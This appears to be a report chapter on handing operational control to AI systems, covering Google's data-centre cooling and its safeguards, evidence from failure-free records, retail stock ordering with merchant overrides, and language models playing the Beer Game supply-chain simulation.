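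When agents handle incidents, engineers mainly receive the ones the agents could not solve. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it is counterproductive to preserve skills in manual repair, which cannot keep up with the volume of work. They want engineers to design limits and check the agents instead. That is reasonable for routine faults but riskier for the rare large failure, when people may have to turn the automation off. When a faulty change disrupted Meta's network in every region in December 2024, its engineers disabled the self-healing systems to prevent further damage, and a large team then spent days on the recovery. Google has built a "red button" that lets engineers halt every agent's actions at once, but after pressing it they have to repair the system themselves.

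## Google's data-centre cooling: from advice to automatic control

The servers that Autopilot and Borg keep busy turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a data centre has to remove that heat before the machines slow down or fail. Google gave AI control of this work in stages. In 2016, an AI system recommended settings to the people running the cooling plant, and by 2018 its successor was applying settings itself.

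### How rules run a cooling plant

In a typical large cooling plant, chilled water absorbs heat from inside the building. A chiller, in effect a giant refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporation. Each machine has a set point, or target value, such as water at 45°F. A rule-based program called the sequence of operations switches machines on and off and determines their set points, and operators adjust the program from experience.

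The machines are hard to control with rules because they affect one another. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of towers and chillers. If the towers work harder, the chillers receive colder water and need less power. Whether that saves energy overall depends on the weather, the building's load and how many machines are running. The plant it describes had 12 settings, which gave about 10 million combinations even with each continuous setting limited to four values. Nobody can write a rule for the best combination in every kind of weather. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) adds that every data centre has its own layout, so rules tuned for one may not suit the next.

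### Advice in 2016

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent to the computers' energy use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would not take the plant outside its limits.

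On a live data centre, the system reduced the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. Total overheads fell by only 15 per cent because they also include electrical losses that cooling does not affect. Evans and Gao include a graph of one day, in which PUE drops when the recommendations are switched on and jumps back up when they are switched off. They do not say how long the test lasted.

The operators also learned from the advice to spread the cooling load across more machines instead of fewer, according to Gamble and Gao (2018) in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. A recommendation every five minutes adds up to 288 a day. Peter Pellerzi, an engineer at Google, says in Google's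 *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that anyone who had to adjust the controls every two minutes would lose their mind.

Operators under that load would probably have approved most proposals unread, like the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. According to Joe Kava, Google's vice-president for data centres, the move to automatic control caused few problems because engineers already trusted the system (ZME Science, 2018).

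### Automatic control in 2018

Every five minutes, the 2018 system sent the plant's sensor readings to software in Google's cloud. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

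People still supplied the judgement, because Google chose to minimise energy use and the operators set the limits of the system's search.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. They explain only some of them, so a few of the purposes below are the likely ones:

| Safeguard | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The system discards actions in which it has low confidence | Acting on a guess when conditions are unfamiliar |
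| The cloud software checks each action against the operators' limits, and the local controller checks it again | A fault in the cloud software or a mistake in one set of limits |
| Software continuously monitors whether the plant is within its constraints | An approved action that has an unsafe result |
| The plant moves to a neutral state if the AI system breaks a constraint | Further harm while people find the cause |
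| Control passes over smoothly | Sudden changes that strain the equipment |
| The cloud and the plant stay in constant communication | A lost connection that leaves the plant following old instructions |
| The old rules remain available | Having no way to cool the building without AI |
| Operators can override the system at any time | Trouble that people notice and the software misses |

These safeguards reduced the potential energy savings. Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it as the technology matured.

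Compared with its historical level, the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12 per cent lower when automatic control began and about 30 per cent lower nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not explain how they allowed for the weather in this before-and-after comparison. The system had not run for a full year, so the later figure covers seasons that the earlier one doesn't. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water. He added that "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does", which is true only if nobody revises the rules.

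### Trials in commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google got better evidence from two three-month trials with Trane Technologies, which supplies control systems for buildings. One was at a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other was at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI system and Trane's rules controlled the cooling on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous day's decisions might still have been having an effect. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads.

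*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI system used 13 per cent less energy than the rules at the mixed-use complex and 9 per cent less at the university. The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as a confirmed example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, because it found no public primary source that settles the matter. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say the core of their own reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the data-centre one.

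In the trials, the system evaluated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings every five minutes. Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each over the next 15 minutes. If their predictions differed widely, the system treated the outcome as uncertain and kept further from the limits. In 5 per cent of its decisions, it tried a promising action with an uncertain outcome to learn from the result. The team retrained the networks every day.

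The system had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Software could enforce the action limits exactly, but it could only predict whether an action would break a sensor limit. The AI system kept to the sensor limits about as often as the rule-based controls did. Fixed rules still determined how many chillers to run, because a chiller could start or stop only once every two hours and the networks did not predict that far ahead.

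These are the main savings and what each was measured against:

| System | Comparison | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | One site, apparently with the recommendations off | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 | Several sites before AI control | 12%, later about 30%, per unit of cooling |
| University, 2021 | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% of plant energy |
| Mixed-use complex, 2021 | Tuned rules on alternate days | 13% of plant energy |

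Much of the gap between savings of 40 per cent and savings of 9 or 13 per cent may come from what the AI was compared with. Trane improved its rules while preparing the buildings for AI, so the AI was measured against better rules than an average plant would have. The buildings were also harder to manage than a data centre, because demand changed with the number of people inside and the system had to coordinate several chillers. It had little data to learn from, since five-minute readings give only about 300 examples a day, whereas Google's 2018 system had more than 80 million examples after its first nine months.

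Savings were also smaller when the weather was hot and the load was high, because the machines were running close to full capacity and the system had few choices left. A firm in a hot climate should therefore expect smaller savings than the average in either trial.

The trials also divided control between companies. The AI system controlled the plant only after Trane's operator turned a switch. Either side could stop the system at any time, and rule-based control resumed automatically if the AI system broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. At its own data centres, by contrast, Google built the system, runs the plant and bears the loss if the servers overheat.

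### What runs now

Google was still using AI to run its cooling plants in early 2025. Pellerzi said then that the system uses weather forecasts to adjust the machines for conditions two hours ahead. It may turn down the chillers and speed up fans and pumps, which can provide the same cooling for less power. Pellerzi recalled savings of between 15 and 40 per cent but was unsure of the numbers. They are probably not a new result, because they match the two figures from 2016, which measured different things.

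Google has less energy left to save than it once did. It reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025, so overheads add 9 units of energy to every 100 that the computers use. In the 2016 test, a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy reduced overheads by 15 per cent. Cutting overheads by 15 per cent today would save about 1.35 units out of 109, or 1.2 per cent of a site's energy.

Padilla and Iyengar (2026), in *Introducing Brazos*, say that newer AI chips routinely give off more than 1,000 watts of heat, which ordinary air cooling cannot handle, so operators pipe liquid to them. Thousands of these chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but a conventional controller responds only after the liquid warms up, which takes three to five minutes.

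The company Phaidra (2026) sells an AI system that monitors the power going into racks of chips and adjusts the cooling before the liquid warms. In live tests, some of them at the cloud company CoreWeave, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with a well-tuned conventional controller. CoreWeave is now extending the system across its liquid-cooled data centres. The figure comes from Phaidra's own announcement and measures temperature spikes, so it cannot be compared with Google's energy savings. The system responds in under ten seconds, which leaves no time for a person to approve each action. A firm that wanted a record of the system's advice before giving it control of the cooling would have to run it without that control and log what it would have done.

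Many operators report savings above 10 per cent from AI cooling, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that these figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save. Google's 2016 result remains the industry's best-known benchmark.

### When a good record justifies automatic control

Google's staged approach seems sensible. The system first gives advice, people monitor how it performs, and it takes control once they trust it. But a record without failures can be weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

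Suppose a system has taken 300 independent actions without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of such a run is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5 per cent when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The record shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were higher, a run this long without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of actions taken without a failure.

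At one action every five minutes, 300 actions take 25 hours, and a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean nearly three failures a day. Showing that failures happen less than once a year would take about 315,000 actions without a failure, or three years of operation.

Even that assumes the actions are independent, and actions five minutes apart are not, because they share the same weather, load and faulty sensors. If a whole day counts as one trial, 300 clean days show only that fewer than 1 per cent of days go wrong, which still allows three or four bad days a year.

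The calculation also covers only the conditions in the record. A system tested from October to March has not run through a heatwave, so its record gives no useful upper limit on how often it would fail in one. A record from air-cooled halls is little guide to liquid cooling. Wangda Zuo, an engineer at Penn State, says in Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%* that existing AI cooling products cannot react well to unfamiliar situations. Zuo's team is developing an alternative, which it has tested only in simulation. The trials with Trane, however, suggest how such a failure could arise.

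In one of those buildings, the sensors inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The rules had not corrected for this difference, but the AI system learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which delivered water at the permitted 45°F. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensors, the same setting would deliver water at 47°F, above the limit, until the system adapted. This risk would not be visible in the system's record, even if the record was long and free of errors.

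A record of advice has another weakness, which is that people have filtered the recommendations. Suppose operators receive 300 recommendations and reject 15 that would have caused trouble. The 285 they carry out all go well, but under automatic control 5 per cent would have failed. A firm considering automatic control therefore needs to know which recommendations people rejected and why. Gamble and Gao do not report how many Google's operators rejected.

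Luo and colleagues had a related problem when they trained their networks. The rule-based system had repeated the same actions so often that the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and load alone, without using the actions. The team discarded the data from the rule-based system, although they had about ten times as much of it, and trained only on days when the AI system was in control. Daily retraining also raises doubt about how far past results apply to the current system, since last month's came from a slightly different version.

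A firm needs more evidence when a failure would cost more. Suppose each automatic action saves $2 compared with the old rule. If a failure costs $100, a failure rate of 1 per cent is acceptable, because the expected loss is $1 per action. If a failure overheats a hall and costs $1 million, the rate must be below one in 500,000. Showing that would take 1.5 million actions without a failure, or more than 14 years.

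No firm will wait that long, so a good record cannot by itself justify automatic control where a failure could do so much damage. The safeguards have to limit that damage. If the local controller rejects dangerous instructions and the old rules can take over within minutes, most mistakes will only waste a little electricity. Google's handover was reasonable mainly for this reason.

The firm then has to test the safeguards, because it seldom uses them and so has little record of how well they work. Pellerzi describes how Google does this for power cuts by deliberately turning equipment off. In one exercise, staff refuelled a site's generators as if in an emergency. They found that a tanker carrying 7,200 gallons could pump out only 300 a minute, so emptying it took at least 24 minutes, which their plans had left out. A firm could also switch off its AI cooling on a hot afternoon to see whether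 the old rules keep the equipment cool enough.

### Adjusting authority by Bayesian updating

In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Matthew Dixon proposes adjusting an AI system's authority continuously instead of in a few large steps. The method averages the system's recommendation with the tested fallback and recalculates the recommendation's weight as evidence arrives.

It begins with the probabilities of some hidden conditions. Suppose a cooling plant's managers think there is a 90 per cent chance that conditions are normal and a 10 per cent chance that they are abnormal. The AI system then reads the latest data and puts the probabilities at 30 and 70 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies each earlier probability by the new one and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of abnormal conditions becomes

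(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21.

Next, the method calculates a score that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H(1 + D)C.

H measures how uncertain the probabilities are, from 0 for certainty to 1 when all the conditions are equally likely. D measures how much the probabilities have just changed, and C is the expected loss. If the loss is 100 under abnormal conditions and 0 under normal ones, the score in this example rises from about 5 to about 16.

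Finally, the method chooses the weight with the best expected result over time, after subtracting penalties. One penalty is the weight multiplied by the score, so a higher score favours giving the AI system less authority. Others cover operational risk, departures from the fallback and the cost of human review. The firm also uses its judgement to set the size of each penalty. The AI system's stated confidence does not change the weight unless the evidence changes too, which is sensible because language models can sound sure when they are wrong.

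The score has a flaw. If the managers become 99 per cent sure that conditions are abnormal and stay sure, uncertainty almost disappears and the score falls to about 8. The penalty for trusting the AI system is then half what it was when they thought trouble was unlikely. The penalty for operational risk may make up for this, but only if the firm sets it high enough.

Dixon's tests use investment decisions. In simulations where the AI system breaks down, following it alone led to an average worst loss of 35 per cent from the peak. The adjusted blend kept this to 12.5 per cent, close to the fallback's 12. When the AI system was improving, the blend grew by 5 per cent a year and the AI system alone by 7.5. The method therefore works something like insurance, giving up some returns to limit losses. It also beat five simpler ways of setting the weight in three of four simulated scenarios, but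 the scoring rewarded caution, which the method is designed to produce.

A replay of real market data is less encouraging. Dixon presents it as a test of whether the AI system gains authority as its evidence improves, and it does. As Dixon made the system's input more reliable, the system's average weight in the blend rose from 17 to 54 per cent. The system's own return for the risk taken nearly doubled, but the blend's fell by more than half, so better evidence did not lead to the better results a firm would also want.

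The method would need changes before it could run a cooling plant. Averaging does not work for deciding how many chillers to run, just as it does not work for shutting down a server, because a plant cannot run one and a half chillers. Updating the weights also cannot reveal a kind of failure that has never happened, so the AI system's weight could rise over a long quiet period just before the first heatwave.

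The trials with Trane used a cruder arrangement that deals with this better. Software could take authority away from the AI system within minutes, but after either company had stopped the AI system manually, only a person at Trane could restore its authority.

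## Retail stock ordering: who has the last word

A shop may reorder a product only once or twice a week, so a person has time to check each order and change it, unlike with a cooling system that changes its settings every five minutes. Many retailers let store managers change orders, or give that power to merchants, the employees who decide what a chain sells. Researchers have measured how well machine-learning systems order compared with older methods, and whether people who override these systems improve the results.

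### The reorder rule

Under the classic rule, a shop orders more of a product when its stock falls to a set level, the reorder point. The remaining stock has to last until the delivery arrives. The reorder point therefore equals the expected demand during that wait, known as the lead time, plus some safety stock, which is slack against unusually high demand:

reorder point = daily demand × lead time + safety factor × standard deviation × √(lead time).

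The standard deviation measures how much demand varies from day to day. The formula uses the square root of the lead time because busy and quiet days partly cancel out.

Suppose a shop sells an average of 40 bars of soap a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and its supplier takes four days to deliver. With a safety factor of 1.65, the reorder point is

40 × 4 + 1.65 × 10 × √4 = 160 + 33 = 193.

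If demand follows a bell curve, a factor of 1.65 gives the shop enough stock in about 95 per cent of lead times. In the simplest theory, that is the right level if being one bar short costs 19 times as much as having one bar too many, because 19 ÷ (19 + 1) is 95 per cent. Whoever chose 1.65 made that judgement about the two costs, perhaps without realising it.

Suppose a promotion doubles demand to 80 bars a day. The shop needs 320 bars to cover the four days, even without safety stock. The rule leaves it 127 bars short, so the shelf is empty after about two and a half days.

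Recalculating the average from past sales doesn't solve this. A common version of the rule uses the last 180 days, so a week of doubled demand would raise the average only from 40 to just under 42. A planner who knows about the promotion can raise the reorder point by hand, but people are not especially good at judging by how much. *Use and misuse of information* (2016) describes experiments in which forecasters knew the average increase in sales from past promotions but still underestimated the effect of the next one, because other details about the products distracted them.

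A learned system can use the promotion calendar directly. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that receives 190 pieces of information about each product, including upcoming promotions, the season, recent social media trends, the supplier and the profit margin.

### Learning the order quantity

Before 2020, the Chinese online retailer JD.com ordered stock in two steps. Machine learning predicted demand and delivery times, and a separate calculation turned the predictions into an order. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2023) suspected that errors in the two predictions were compounding in the calculation. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, they replaced both steps with one neural network that computes the order quantity directly from the data.

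To get examples of good orders for training the network, the researchers took past orders and worked out, with hindsight, what quantity would have been cheapest. For example, suppose deliveries arrive ten days apart, holding a unit costs 12 a day and being a unit short costs 88 a day. A unit bought for the tenth day costs 108 to hold for nine days, but going without it costs only 88. A unit for the ninth day costs 96 to hold for eight days, and going without it costs 176, because the customer waits two days for the next delivery. The best order therefore covers demand for the first nine days, less any stock left over.

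The network also gives its forecasts of demand and delivery time. If it suggests a strange order, staff can check whether one of the forecasts looks wrong.

JD.com tested the network for about a month in spring 2020, on tea sets and groceries, with the same costs of 12 and 88. The network ordered 1,052 products, which made 6,097 combinations of product and warehouse. Qi and colleagues compared these with an equal number of similar combinations that stayed on the two-step system:

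| | Month before | Test month |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, products moved to the network | 1,569 | 1,095 |
| Average cost, comparison products | 1,674 | 1,837 |
| Days out of stock, products moved to the network | 24% | 17% |
| Days out of stock, comparison products | 22% | 26% |

In the test month, costs were 40 per cent lower with the network. Marketing and retail teams had volunteered the products, so the sample was not random, and these products were already slightly cheaper to manage. Allowing for that difference reduces the saving to about 37 per cent. The test also covered only two groups of products, in a month when China's economy was starting to recover from the first pandemic lockdowns and the old system was doing worse than usual.

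Amazon trained its system differently. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues point out in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) that an order chosen with hindsight ignores uncertainty, because demand is already known by then. Their system instead places orders in a simulated replay of past data, without seeing what comes next. The simulator calculates the cash those orders would have earned, and training adjusts the network to earn more. This works if the size of Amazon's orders does not affect demand, prices or delivery times, because the simulator can then calculate how a different order would have turned out, much as Google's Autopilot could for a different memory limit.

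The records show only what customers bought, so they first need correcting for demand that went unmet while products were out of stock. Amazon estimates this unmet demand from visits to the product's web page. If 600 people viewed a product while it was in stock and 60 bought it, another 400 views while it was out of stock suggest about 40 lost sales.

In simulation, Madeka and colleagues scored each method against an ideal system given perfect information about the future, whose score was set at 100. A standard ordering formula scored 65 and the learned system scored 79. The same formula with a simple adjustment for delivery times scored 74, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement was available without learned ordering.

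Amazon then ran a live test on 10,000 products for 26 weeks, randomly assigning each to the learned system or the existing one, which used the standard formula. The learned system held about 12 per cent less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than JD.com's. But the test did not include the adjusted formula, so it cannot show how much of the reduction required a learned system.

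### Alibaba's system since 2025

Both systems were promising, but reinforcement learning was still hard to rely on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that in earlier benchmark studies it matched good simple rules on some classic stock problems only after extensive tuning, and that specialised methods often beat it. At Alibaba, a single tuning run took about 24 hours. The company had used the technique on some of its products since 2020, but it had to train a separate model for each group of similar products and keep a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them.

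Xie and colleagues avoided this by building part of the old rule into the new system. Under a base-stock rule, a firm sets a target for its total stock and orders enough to reach it. If the target is 500 units, and the firm has 200 in the warehouse and 150 on the way, it orders another 150. In DeepStock, the neural network sets the target and the subtraction stays fixed. The network does this by choosing how much weight to give each of five figures: recent sales, longer-term sales, a near-term forecast, a longer-term forecast and a constant.

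This makes the system less likely to make obvious mistakes, such as placing a large order when the warehouse is already full. In one test on past data, after ten tuning runs for each version, the share of days out of stock was 10 percentage points higher without this structure than with it, and stock was held for six days longer. The structure is not a hard limit, because the network can still learn an absurd target, which the subtraction will then turn into an absurd order.

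Alibaba first tried DeepStock in July 2024 on a tenth of its imported products. Relative to the other imported products, their time in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days and they ran out slightly less often. But Alibaba had chosen products with serious stock problems, so they had unusual room to improve.

In April 2025, Alibaba extended DeepStock to all its imported products and 87 per cent of its domestic ones. It compared the results with a simulation of the old system under that month's actual conditions. DeepStock held imported products for one day less and domestic products for two days less, with no noticeable difference in how often they ran out. These figures are a better guide than the pilot. Alibaba estimates that the change would reduce stock worth 5 billion yuan by 350 million, saving about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. By October 2025, DeepStock was ordering every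 product that Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall, in more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

The company aims to retrain the system every six weeks or so on the latest 90 days of data. Before a yearly sale, that data will not include the previous year's sale, so the system may have to rely heavily on the forecasts it receives.

JD.com, Amazon and Alibaba each compared one automated method with another. Their results are good evidence for replacing an older algorithm, but they do not show whether a merchant should be able to change the orders the new one generates.

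### Merchants and the model

The best evidence on that question comes from car parts retailers. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a retailer that has nearly half a million parts to choose from but room for only about 25,000 in an average store. A model predicts which parts will sell in each store, and a few managers can override its choices.

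Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested such overrides at a car-parts retailer, where a software tool had recommended removing certain products from certain stores. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15 per cent of those stores and let merchants decide whether to keep the product in the rest. The experiment therefore concerns which products to stock, not how many of each to order.

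The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. In one of the paper's supplementary analyses, the gain from overriding on a growing product was roughly two and a half to four times the loss on an older one, but growing products were a minority, so overrides lost money overall. A retailer could therefore earn more by letting merchants override the tool only for growing products than by allowing all overrides or none.

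This is probably because a new product has little sales history for a model to learn from, so the merchant's knowledge of it matters more. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved forecasts when data were limited or conditions uncertain, but did harm when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. For example, a merchant might keep a slow-selling part to please a supplier.

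A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to decide on stock. Their changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with leaving the forecast alone.

The two results may differ because the merchants were changing different things. A merchant who corrects a forecast supplies information, and the algorithm still weighs the cost of too much stock against the cost of too little. A merchant who keeps a product that the tool would remove also takes over that weighing. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not prove it, because the first covered only products that the tool had marked for removal, where merchants could only keep more stock than it advised,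 while the second covered a broader range.

Changing a forecast can also make it worse. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change. The variance of the error, a measure of how widely it scatters, changes by

var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The first term is the scatter that the merchant adds. The second is negative if the merchant tends to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. In the experiment, the change was 2,361.2 − 2 × 2,064.8 = −1,768.4, so the merchants removed more error than they added. But a merchant who adjusts a forecast in the right direction can still make it worse. If a forecast is 20 units too low and the merchant raises it by 50, it becomes 30 units too high.

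The benefit of the merchants' changes varied widely between products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by their gross profit in the previous year. About two-thirds of the total benefit came from the top tenth, and nearly all the rest from the next tenth. For products between the 20th and 40th percentiles, the merchants' changes reduced profits. As in the earlier experiment, growing products benefited much more than established ones.

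The 24 merchants changed the forecasts for about 82 per cent of established products with high gross profits, where their changes helped, but also for 79 per cent of those with low gross profits. A firm that let them adjust only the top fifth would have kept nearly all the benefit and spared them most of the work.

### What staff see that the system misses

Store managers may depart from a system's advice for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

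The system's designers had left out the cost of handling goods in the store. For example, if its orders would bring 300 cases on Tuesday and 900 on Friday, and the staff can shelve 600 a day, 300 cases would sit in the back room on Friday while there were gaps on the shelves. A manager who moves 300 cases from Friday to Tuesday gets all the stock onto the shelves but holds some of it for longer, so the change looks like a mistake if only the cost of holding stock is counted.

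Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers improved on the system. They then built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it balanced the workload better than the managers did, with similar average stock. The study used ordinary business records, so it cannot isolate the effect of overriding on profit as the car-parts experiments could, but it does identify a real cost that the system left out.

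Other managers' changes are harder to defend. A field experiment reported in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers repeatedly delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* warns that people's cognitive limits can make discretion backfire and cause "self-inflicted stockouts". For example, a shop that stocks 30 loaves and sells out by noon records sales of 30, though customers may have wanted 50. A manager who trusts the sales figure will order 30 again and sell out again. Amazon corrects for such lost sales, but a manager looking at yesterday's total may not think to.

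At Alibaba, an algorithm tells the workers who pack parcels which box to use and how to arrange the items. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which slowed packing overall. Sometimes the workers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times, the instructions were too awkward to follow exactly, or the workers preferred not to.

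Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to enforce the original ones. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and their average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

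A retailer that wants its stock-ordering system to learn from overrides has to find out which ones worked. A system that learned to imitate the manager with the 30 loaves would repeat the mistake in every store. A packing algorithm doesn't need data on why a worker wants the larger box, because switching takes the same time whatever the reason.

### Who sets the objective

The evidence for removing overrides is strongest for mature and declining products, where Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants lost money. Overrides have the most support for growing and highly profitable products, and for costs the system leaves out. Both car-parts experiments used random assignment, so they deserve more weight on profit than the supermarket study. None of this research tested merchants against a system that uses as much information as DeepStock.

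Better systems will probably weaken one argument for overrides, because a merchant has less to add when the system already uses data on promotions and social media trends. But more data will not make a system account for shelving costs if its designers have set it to minimise something else. Somebody has to notice the omission and change the objective.

If a retailer removes overrides, real authority over stock moves from its merchants to whoever sets the ordering system's objective. At Alibaba, staff enter business goals such as availability and stock turnover into the company's operational software, and these automatically become weights in DeepStock's training. In tests on past data, Alibaba valued a one-percentage-point fall in the share of days out of stock about as much as holding two days' less stock.

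That number can determine which ordering policy a retailer should choose. Suppose one policy leaves products out of stock on 5 per cent of days and holds 30 days' stock, while another leaves them out of stock on 4 per cent of days and holds 33 days' stock. If a one-point reduction in out-of-stock days is worth two extra days' stock, the retailer should choose the first policy, because the second requires three. If somebody raises that value to four days, the second is better. A merchant who overrides an order affects one product, but this change could alter orders for a million combinations of product and warehouse.

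Xie and colleagues do not report whether Alibaba's merchants can still override an order, or who decides the exchange rate. Central control replaces the habits of 24 merchants with one stated objective, which is easier to examine. But a bad objective affects every product at once, and if merchants cannot override orders, those who might notice the problem cannot correct it.

A retailer that lets merchants override the system can test whether this raises profits by repeating Kesavan and Kushwaha's method. It could block overrides in a random 15 per cent of stores, allow them in the others and compare profits by type of product, which would be impossible if it had abolished overrides everywhere. It can then end overrides for the products where they reduce profits. For the remaining products, it can try to find out what the merchants know and decide whether to add that information to the system.

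## Language models running a simulated supply chain

An ordering system like Alibaba's decides only what one retailer needs. The retailer's orders become the demand its supplier has to meet, and the supplier's orders become demand for the next firm in the chain. If every firm handed its ordering to an AI system, one system's poor choice could disrupt all the others. Researchers have tested this by having language models play the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that simulates a four-firm supply chain.

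### How the Beer Game produces the bullwhip effect

*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, traces the game to Jay Forrester, who wanted to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric. The players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every firm ships as much as it can of what its customer has ordered. The player then decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain or, at the factory, how many to brew. An order takes a week or two to reach the supplier, and the beer takes about two more weeks to arrive.

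A case in stock costs a firm $0.50 a week, and a case it owes to its customer costs $1 a week. Players try to keep the total cost of the chain low, but they cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys. In the standard game, the public buys 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. That one increase usually sets off swings in orders that grow at each step from retailer to factory, which is called the bullwhip effect.

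The swings can grow even if every player follows a sensible rule. Suppose each firm orders enough each week to bring its total (stock plus cases on order, minus cases owed) up to four weeks of expected demand. Each week it also moves its forecast a quarter of the way towards the latest order. At 4 cases a week, the target is 16. When the public buys 8, the retailer's total falls to 8. Its forecast rises from 4 to 5 and its target to 20, so it orders 12. The wholesaler's total then falls to 4, its forecast rises to 6 and its target to 24, so it orders 20. By the same steps, the distributor orders 36 and the factory brews 68, so 4 extra cases of public demand lead the factory to make 64 extra.

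People often do worse than this because they forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received. A player who is 10 cases short may order 10 cases three weeks in a row and end up with 30.

### Replacing the players with language models

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four firms its own copy of a language model. Every week, software sent each copy a prompt with its firm's costs, stock, backlog and latest incoming order, and the model returned the number of cases to order. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts.

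The researchers also tried two changes to the set-up. One was a budget that limited how much each agent could order. The other was an "orchestrator", a program that had access to information from the whole chain and sent every agent a report of what the public had bought that week.

| Who ran the chain | Average cost over 20 weeks | Compared with students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | $3,207 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | 266% more |
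| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 121% more |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 33% less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | 35% less |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with budget and shared demand | $1,063 | 67% less |
| Qwen | $728 | 77% less |
| Qwen, with budget and shared demand | $652 | 80% less |

The current version of the paper reports a saving of up to 80 per cent. Earlier versions reported 67 per cent, the result for Llama 4 Maverick over 30 games. The 80 per cent figure comes from a much smaller model, which is named Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text and Qwen2.5 3B in its results table.

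Older models did badly. Long and colleagues wrote in the earlier article that some of them ran up costs about ten times as high as those of human teams, but the worst in the published results, Llama 3.3 70B, had costs 3.7 times as high. In more than 25 per cent of cases, two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, failed to give their order in the format that the software could read. A firm using them would have needed a fallback rule for the weeks when no usable order arrived.

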